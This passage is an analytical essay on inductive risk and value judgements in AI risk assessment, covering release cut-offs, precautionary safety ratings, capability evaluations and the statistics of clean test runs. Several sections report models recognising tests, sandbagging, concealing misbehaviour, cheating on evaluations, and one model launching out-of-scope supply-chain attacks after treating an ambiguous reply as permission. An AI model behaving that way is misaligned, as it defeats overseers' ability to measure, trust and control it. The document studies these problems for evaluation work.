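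The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, took up the idea after philosophers had paid it little attention for decades. She starts from Hempel's four possible outcomes, in which a scientist accepts a true hypothesis, rejects a false one, accepts a false one or rejects a true one. If the hypothesis is that an AI system is dangerous, wrongly accepting it is a false alarm, and wrongly rejecting it is a missed danger.

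### How the cost of error sets the cut-off

We can state the argument exactly for a simple choice between releasing and withholding a system. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, M the loss from releasing a dangerous system, and F the loss from withholding a safe one. Correct decisions cause no loss.

| Decision | Cost if the system is dangerous | Cost if the system is harmless |
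|---|---|---|
| Release | M | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | F |

The expected cost of releasing is pM, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p)F. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

The cut-off is a 1% probability of danger if missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Suppose two assessors have read the same test results and agree that p, the probability that the system is dangerous, is 5%. Both think that a needless delay would cost $10 million. The first assessor thinks a missed danger would cost $990 million, so she wants to withhold the system, because the expected cost is $49.5 million if it is released and $9.5 million if it is withheld. The second thinks a missed danger would cost only $10 million. This lowers the expected cost of release to $0.5 million and leaves the expected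 cost of withholding at $9.5 million, so he wants to release the system.

People can disagree about M partly over facts, such as how many computers an attack would disable. But someone also has to decide how to compare deaths with lost income, and whose losses count. In Douglas's examples from chemical regulation, a false alarm leads to excessive regulation, which industry pays for, while a missed danger harms public health. An AI developer that counted only its own losses could reach a 50% cut-off in a case where the public, counting everyone's losses, would reach 1%.

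"There is a 5% chance that this system is dangerous" doesn't imply that anyone should withhold it. That conclusion needs two further premises, one about how bad each error would be and one about how to choose between options with uncertain results. In the formula, the second premise is that we should choose the option with the lower expected loss, which is harder to defend when one of the losses is catastrophic. Evidence alone settles neither premise. An assessor who writes "this model is too risky to release" has relied on both, even if the report never mentions them.

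### Value judgements inside the analysis

An advocate of the Red Book's scheme could accept all of this and say that officials should set the cut-off. Douglas answers that scientists take inductive risks long before anyone accepts a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

In an invented test, a model attempts ten hacking tasks. A dangerous model has a 70% chance of solving each task, and a harmless one has a 40% chance. If the testers flag every model that solves at least five tasks, they will flag about 37% of harmless models and miss about 5% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to seven reduces the false alarms to about 5%, but the test then misses 35% of dangerous models. With 40 tasks and a threshold of 22, both error rates fall below 5%, but collecting more data costs money. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for one two-year cancer study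 with 200 rats. With the data they can afford, the testers still have to decide which error to make more often.

Classifying data raises the same difficulty. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, in which they examined slides of rats' livers for tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three tumour counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. According to Douglas, the new count led the state of Maine to relax its regulation of dioxins. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but will probably make dioxins look safer than they are, and one who calls every doubtful growth cancerous will do the reverse.

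Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because their leanings would then affect the treated and untreated animals about equally. It could not fully work here, because slides from the two higher-dose groups, which had most of the doubtful growths, also showed acute liver damage that the pathologists could recognise.

OpenAI makes comparable choices when it scores its models' test results. A model sometimes refuses to answer a biology question, so the testers can't tell whether it knew the answer. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide an ability. In its simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial therefore has about a 56% chance of passing. With both rules, OpenAI accepts more false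 alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. That is reasonable for a safety test, but it would be a poor way to measure a model's reliability for advertising.

Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values from an indirect one. Treating a company's wish to release a model as evidence that the model is harmless would give values a direct role where they don't belong. In their indirect role, values affect how much evidence an assessor requires before relying on a claim. A tester can reasonably demand more evidence of safety because a mistake could kill people, but she would be falsifying the data if she reported a failed task as a success because she wanted the model banned.

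### Reporting probabilities and leaving the verdict to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's premise that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. This approach is attractive for AI because a school, a bank and a virology laboratory might all use the same estimate of how often a model gives dangerous advice, though a mistake would have different consequences for each. No single verdict of "safe enough" would suit all three, but each could put the estimate into its own version of the formula.

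Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgement. This answer is incomplete, because someone can be about 5% confident that it will rain without having accepted any hypothesis about their confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but tries to defend its conclusion. She completes this part of the argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. Other people will rely on a published number, so before publishing it an assessor has to decide that the analysis has gone far enough, and stopping too early could do harm.

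The choice of method can also change the estimate. For the thousand harmless trials described earlier, three methods gave zero, about 0.1% and about 0.3%. If a missed danger is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for release is 0.2%. The first two estimates fall below that and support release, while the third is above it and supports withholding. Publishing the number of trials and the method solves this particular problem, because readers can redo the calculation.

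The choice of what to measure is harder to redo. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) points out that an analyst can assign probabilities only after selecting the outcomes and drawing the boundaries of the system. An estimate of how often a chatbot helps with weapons leaves out users who become dependent on it, even if the estimate is accurate. Douglas argues that when inductive risks lie deep in the analysis, as with the rat livers, officials never see them. If scientists refused to think about the consequences of such errors, nobody would.

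### Hedging the claim

In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists could instead avoid value judgements by weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a number, state the assumptions on which a result depends, or say that something is possible without saying how likely it is. If a claim is nearly certain to be true, how bad an error would be hardly matters. For a claim with a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, rejection makes sense only if wrongly accepting the claim would be at least about a billion times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

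This is the best defence of the division of labour, and it works well for much of what an assessor has to report. People with very different values can accept the claim that a model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, for example. The defence works less well for the claims that officials most want. An assessor who is sure only that the chance of a catastrophe lies between zero and 20% can truthfully say so, but that is little help to someone whose cut-off is 1%.

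Writers of hedged claims also have to choose their wording. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, and that it could not rule this out. Both statements were true, but the first alone would probably reassure readers, while the second alone might worry them. Whoever decides which one goes in the summary has to think about what people will do after reading it.

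Steele argues that, for practical reasons, science advisers can't avoid value judgements because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. OpenAI's framework shows why this is plausible. Its headline ratings have only a few levels, while testers can hold beliefs with any degree of confidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do what the High threshold describes. The tester can write "30%" in an internal memo, but the company still has to treat the model as High or not, and either choice discards information. Treating it as High protects the public from a missed danger but may restrict customers needlessly.

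The dispute continues among people who study risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to Brian MacGillivray, who rejects the argument from inductive risk, at least for risk assessment, and defends the value-free ideal. They concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument, but hold that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The formula above supports their view to some extent, since an assessor can use it to work out exactly what to do once M and F have values, but not to find those values.

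The Red Book's distinction is still useful, though it can't mark the point where values begin. An estimate of how often a filter fails depends far less on values than a decision to release the model behind it does. Larger samples and published raw results reduce the influence of values further. Stating the remaining choices lets a critic see how different ones would change the result.

### A checklist instead of intuition

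In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) try to take some of the judgement out of AI risk assessment. They focus on companies that use AI in their own business and score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. They argue that these scores depend heavily on intuition, and that people who want a project to go ahead tend to score its risks too low. They replace the broad questions about likelihood and impact with 64 factors that somebody can check. To judge how likely a biased result is, for example, a team would look up whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often similar incidents have happened.

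The team then turns the factors into scores. As a rule of thumb, a score starts at 1 and rises by one point for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that is both very sensitive and very valuable, three factors apply, so the impact of a data leak scores at least 4. The overall score is

Risk = Likelihood × Impact × (1 − Control effectiveness/5).

With a likelihood of 2, an impact of 4 and controls rated 3, the risk comes to 3.2.

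The checklist makes the assessors' reasoning visible. An executive or auditor can ask for the evidence behind each point, and a team can't rate a system as low-risk just because it feels safe. But value judgements remain in the choice of factors and in the arithmetic. Multiplying the scores ranks a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) level with a rare disaster (1 × 5), which is the weakness Kaplan and Garrick saw in "probability times consequence". If the controls have the top rating, the risk score is zero however bad the harm would be. Counting each factor as one point also treats them as equally important, although Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the result.

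They don't claim to have eliminated subjective judgement, and they say that doing so is "neither possible nor desirable". They also acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the method in practice. They are motivated partly by a US executive order and an AI Action Plan that demand objective AI systems, free from ideological bias. The passages they quote are about the output of the government's AI systems, so it isn't clear that these policies apply to a company's risk assessments. A better reason for a checklist comes from Rudner, who thought that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains.

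### Precautionary classifications

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's safety framework requires these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model on some relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. The company concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

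Anthropic's rules require the stronger safeguards when a model reaches the threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anyone who wants to use the weaker safeguards must therefore supply the evidence. Troxell and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in engineering, where calling something a "risk" can start a long analysis during which the hazard stays in place, because those who say the risk is unacceptable bear the burden of proof.

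The error-cost formula shows why such a rule can be sensible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model can help someone build a weapon. If it can, releasing it without safeguards would cost $900 million, and safeguards costing $1 million would prevent nine-tenths of that harm. Needlessly withholding the model would cost $100 million.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
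| Release without extra safeguards | $45 million |
| Release with safeguards | $5.5 million |
| Withhold | $95 million |

At 5%, the company should act as if the model were dangerous when it decides on safeguards, but not when it decides whether to release the model at all. This is consistent because a false alarm does much less harm when it leads to extra safeguards than when it blocks a release. A company can therefore justify precautionary safeguards by comparing expected losses, without relying on the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete.

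For Anthropic, the known drawbacks of a false alarm were that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests and would need somewhat more computing power. The company could also remove the safeguards later if it found that the model was below the threshold. It also wanted to practise using the safeguards before a later model made them compulsory. That practice would be useful even if Opus 4 wasn't dangerous, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

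OpenAI reasoned similarly about biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice enough to reach the High threshold for biology, but treated it as High because earlier models had already come close. Each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but several together could move a model past the threshold.

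*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said that they couldn't be sure the model had the dangerous ability, but that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. This reasoning applies Rudner's argument to a product launch, because the speaker thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous.

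The High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026 was based on a more explicit rule. OpenAI used three groups of tests and regarded good results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that failed any of them was therefore below High, while one that passed them all might or might not be High. A few months earlier, OpenAI had said outright that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High, though it expected models to do so soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three groups, so "cannot rule out" had a more definite meaning here than it would for an untested model.

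The evidence was still mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, it solved none of them. An assessor mainly worried about needless restriction could have given more weight to Irregular's result and waited.

The rule can also lead to error in the other direction. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent described test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more time might bring out further abilities. A model that fails a necessary test might therefore have passed it under better conditions, so the conclusion that it "does not reach High" carries more inductive risk than the wording suggests.

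### "We cannot rule it out" and "it is so"

Suppose an assessor says "the model has this ability" only when at least 95% sure, "we have ruled it out" only when the chance that the model has it is below 1%, and "we cannot rule it out" in all other cases. The 95% threshold guards against false alarms. The 1% threshold guards against missed dangers, and so does saying "we cannot rule it out" if safeguards go with it. If no action follows, that statement protects nobody, even though it is almost certain to be true.

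At a probability of 10%, an assessor who says that the model has the ability will be wrong nine times out of ten, but applying the safeguards may still be the right decision. The cut-off for stating a claim can differ from the cut-off for acting on a possibility because the errors have different consequences. This answers a commenter under the online post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Anthropic can treat a model as if it had reached ASL-3 while the claim that it has done so is unproven.

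This distinction is easily lost. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex says that the company could not be certain the model had High capabilities, but Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's headline about ChatGPT agent, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), also left out the uncertainty, although the article's first sentence says only that the model "might" raise the risk. Anyone who remembers the stronger versions will think that OpenAI had confirmed the danger. If the model later proves harmless, they may decide that the company was exaggerating, when it had only acted on a possibility.

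A precautionary classification can also outlast the uncertainty that justified it. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about biology for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and was still applying the High safeguards for biology to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for research that would resolve the uncertainty. Outsiders know which side of the company's cut-off the model fell on, but not the cut-off itself or the probability. A health ministry that fears a missed danger more than the company does can't tell from a "High" classification whether to ask for more.

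## Evidence from tests of what models can do

A rating such as "High" rests largely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers prompt and equip it to do its best. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers first work out how a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful activity, because they can't, for example, let a model attack a real power company. Next they try to get the model to do these tasks, and they score the results. If the score crosses a threshold, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the release.

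The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The threat was an attacker who already has access to a company's network and wants to take over all of it. As a proxy, AISI had built a simulated corporate network, or "range", where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI instructed the model to carry out the attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

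The range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access. That falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns well-defended targets. Knowing whether a model is above or below such a threshold does not settle whether anyone should accept its risk.

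### What it means to have a capability

Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten, so it isn't obvious that it had the capability to take over the network. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model may have no intentions, so "trying" needs a special sense here. For a tester, the practical counterpart is to direct the model at the task with clear instructions and suitable tools.

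On this account, a failed test may show only that the prompting was weak. A model may fail because the instructions were ambiguous, because it lacked a tool, or because its safety training led it to refuse. In each case, the model did not "try" under suitable conditions, so the failure is poor evidence that it lacks the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, and warns against inferring anything from one failed item, since the cause may be an accident of text generation or an error in reading the model's answer.

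How reliable a model must be depends on the consequences of failure. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that finishes the range three times in ten is therefore useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but less useful to one whose first failure would alert the defenders. A 30% success rate would be useless to a company that wanted a model to guard its network.

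Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty about the success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The interval for 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so on this range alone the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had done before, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

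### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, further training or new software around it. Testers have no principled method for telling whether they have brought out a model's best performance.

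In one test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model different tools and a different way of working. It exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its single-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

A limit on tokens can have the same effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models' scores changed as they were allowed to use more tokens. No model tested finished the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take human experts about 40 minutes. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks that take experts about 4 hours. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out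 is a lower bound on what the model can do. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk.

Taken strictly, the argument against upper bounds seems too strong, because it would mean that no amount of failure ever counts for much. AISI also found that on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. When a score levels off like this, too small a budget no longer explains the failure, although better tools or more training might still raise the score. Ruling out more such explanations gives better grounds for doubting that the model has the capability.

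For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept a weaker kind of upper bound, at least in principle. Testers only need to find everything that attackers could get a model to do, which may be less than everything it could do. Testers may have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't get the model to do something, less skilled attackers with less access will probably fail too. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them, and a state's experts may be more skilled than the testers. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has discovered.

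An upper bound on what a model can do is most credible when it specifies whose efforts it covers. Suppose testers claim that no amateur with $10,000 and a month to spare could get a model to break into a bank. They can support this by making a stronger attempt than such an amateur could and still failing. Claiming that the model can't break into a bank at all would require evidence about every tool and training method that anyone might try.

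### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart want developers who infer safety from capability tests to publish and justify their assumptions. For an existing model, a developer would have to show that the testers considered every relevant route to harm and adequately brought out the model's capabilities. The developer would also have to show that a model that fails the proxy tasks could not succeed at the real activity they stand in for.

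AISI's second range, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, shows how a proxy can fail. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers and did not finish. AISI acknowledged that this doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. An attacker who started closer to the equipment would not have needed to get past those computers.

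A proxy can also be too easy. Success on a network without defenders doesn't show that a model could take over a well-defended one. Failure on an easy test is more reassuring than failure on a hard one, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a similar network with defenders. The best proxy for raising an alarm is therefore harder than the best proxy for giving reassurance, and a single test will rarely be good for both.

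Developers make further assumptions when they use tests to predict what later models will do. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor may not be necessary for the dangerous capability, or may appear at the same time because both have the same cause. Even if the precursor comes first, the dangerous capability may follow before the next scheduled test. The industrial range was unsolved in AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, but in the second report, about a month later, a newer version of the model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

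They propose that regulators have outside experts review the developer's assumptions, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. The review is easier to defend, because listing assumptions takes little work and helps readers see how much they can conclude from a clean test result. The rule for stopping development would have drastic consequences if they are right that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for models that act autonomously. Anyone defending a halt on those grounds also has to argue that the remaining risk is too high to accept.

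### What 300 harmless runs show

Testers also run a model many times to estimate how often it does something harmful. Suppose that they run it 300 times and see no harmful act. If p is the true rate of harmful acts and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

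As a rule of thumb, if a model does nothing harmful in n test runs, the upper bound on its rate of harmful acts is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful acts over a million uses, though the true number may be zero. Establishing a very low rate takes many more runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Harmful acts this allows in a million uses |
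|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% refers to the method: a model with a rate of 1% would complete 300 runs without a harmful act only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. A model with a rate of 0.1%, which would commit about 1,000 harmful acts in a million uses, would pass the same test about 74% of the time.

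Independence matters because repeated runs may add no new information. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 prompts repeated 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the prompt. The testers then have only 10 observations, and the upper bound is about 26% of the prompts that users might write.

Test runs also have to resemble real use. If 1% of real uses were long sessions in which the model worked unattended, and it did harm in a fifth of these and nowhere else, it would do harm about 2,000 times in a million uses. Testers who tried only short conversations would never see this harm, however many they ran. Even 300 runs chosen at random from real use would miss it about 55% of the time. A random sample also doesn't show how often the model would do harm for people who look for prompts that lead to it, since such prompts will be more common in their sessions than in anyone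 else's.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It said readers should interpret that absence alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the findings on whether the model recognises tests.

### When a model recognises a test

A test that finds no bad behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests frontier models, observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

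Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 300 runs as tests, always behaves well in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only the other 30 runs then give information about real use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If the model recognises every run, the runs give no useful upper bound. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

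A model that recognizes it is being tested can also make a capability test unreliable. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide its abilities. Training the model on examples of the task may reveal those abilities, but humans have no examples of an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

Some testers set traps, known as honeypots, in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. If the model does the harm, the testers have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be trustworthy or it may have recognised the trap. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some overt bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the models might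 have learned to avoid detection. Fewer visible failures could therefore mean either that models behave better or that they hide misbehaviour better, and testers would need other evidence, such as access to the developer's training process and internal monitoring, to tell which.

### Ability and propensity

In the 32-step range, AISI told the model to attack, so the result measures ability. Propensity is how readily a model does a harmful thing it can do, and testers have to study it by leaving the choice to the model. AISI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released it to the public. In a simulated security test, AISI recorded whether the model attacked software outside the scope of its task. The model's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block such activity) were off.

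*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

A completed attack requires both propensity and ability:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

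With invented numbers, Sol might have attempted an attack in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, completing attacks in 6.3% of all runs. Astra might have attempted one in 36.5% of runs and succeeded in four-fifths of those, completing attacks in 29.2%. Sol would then have had the greater propensity to attack, but completed fewer attacks only because it was less skilled. The rate of completed attacks alone can't rule this out. But AISI also reported that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, so a difference in propensity probably explains at least part of the gap.

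The instructions may explain another part. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The rate might have been much lower if a supervisor had answered "no". The 29.2% therefore applies to a model working without human supervision or active filters, under somewhat ambiguous instructions.

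OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This fits the company's earlier test with planted decoys, where only Sol attacked. Both sets of results can be right, because how likely a model is to violate restrictions depends on the situation. An average over many situations can improve while behaviour in one of them gets worse. For someone deciding how to use Astra, the tests that most resemble the intended use deserve more weight than the overall average.

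AISI says the main limitation of its simulations is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its environment was not real. Such signs might lead a model to attack more freely because nobody would get hurt, or to hold back because it might be under test. A more realistic simulation would reduce this problem but could introduce a new danger. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they can do. In one such evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

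### How scoring changes the finding

METR measures a model's capability by its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. In many runs, the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The time horizon estimate depends on how those runs are treated.

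| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured 50% horizon even when its behavior is the same. In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solving 6 honestly, failing 4 and cheating on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers exclude the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are longer than the model's 50% horizon in the first case but within it in the other two.

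Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model solved the task honestly, but it probably understates the model's ability, since some runs that ended in cheating might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model reached the required result by any means. This can overstate its skill at the intended task, because a flaw in the test environment may have no equivalent in real work. Excluding runs with cheating can also bias the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. In METR's case, it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

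The 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours around the 11.3-hour estimate assumes one scoring rule and leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use. A reader who saw only that estimate and its interval would therefore think 71 hours very unlikely. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It nevertheless judged, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

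Cheating is common enough to affect other tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it in some of the institute's cyber tests. According to the news site The Decoder, the rates range from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and that monitor can miss cases. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was no substitute for monitoring.

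Cheating weakens the claim that success on a test conclusively establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, because a passing result shows that a model can do a task only if the model actually did it. For this reason, AISI reads the transcripts of its published capability tests. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results.

### From a simulated network to a real one

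AISI had admitted that its early ranges were easy targets, so it spent five months building a harder one, with stronger protections and no planted route for an attack. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through, but two had by the start of December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI described the results as minimum capabilities and thought the models could probably do more.

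Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 78%. But this figure applies only to the network AISI tested, where a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Every run had the same error, so further runs on that network couldn't show how much the error had helped the models. AISI plans to correct it in the next version and to test models from starting points inside and outside the network.

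The test also differed from a real attack in ways that AISI had chosen or accepted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models ran without their safeguards and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which requires trials with people.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Help Net Security, he still considered it "perhaps likely" that some British companies have networks the newest models could break into without human help, and he advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. His estimate combined the test with what the NCSC knows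 about the security practices it commonly finds. The test alone couldn't support the estimate, because measuring a model's ability, however precisely, doesn't show how many companies have networks weak enough for it to break into.

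## Evidence from trials with human participants

A model that can answer a dangerous question helps a criminal only if the criminal asks it, recognises a good answer and manages to act on it. Tests without human users leave these steps out. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and novices with access to AI models averaged 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have scored lower partly because they used older models. But the study behind their score, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that models working alone often did better than novices using them.

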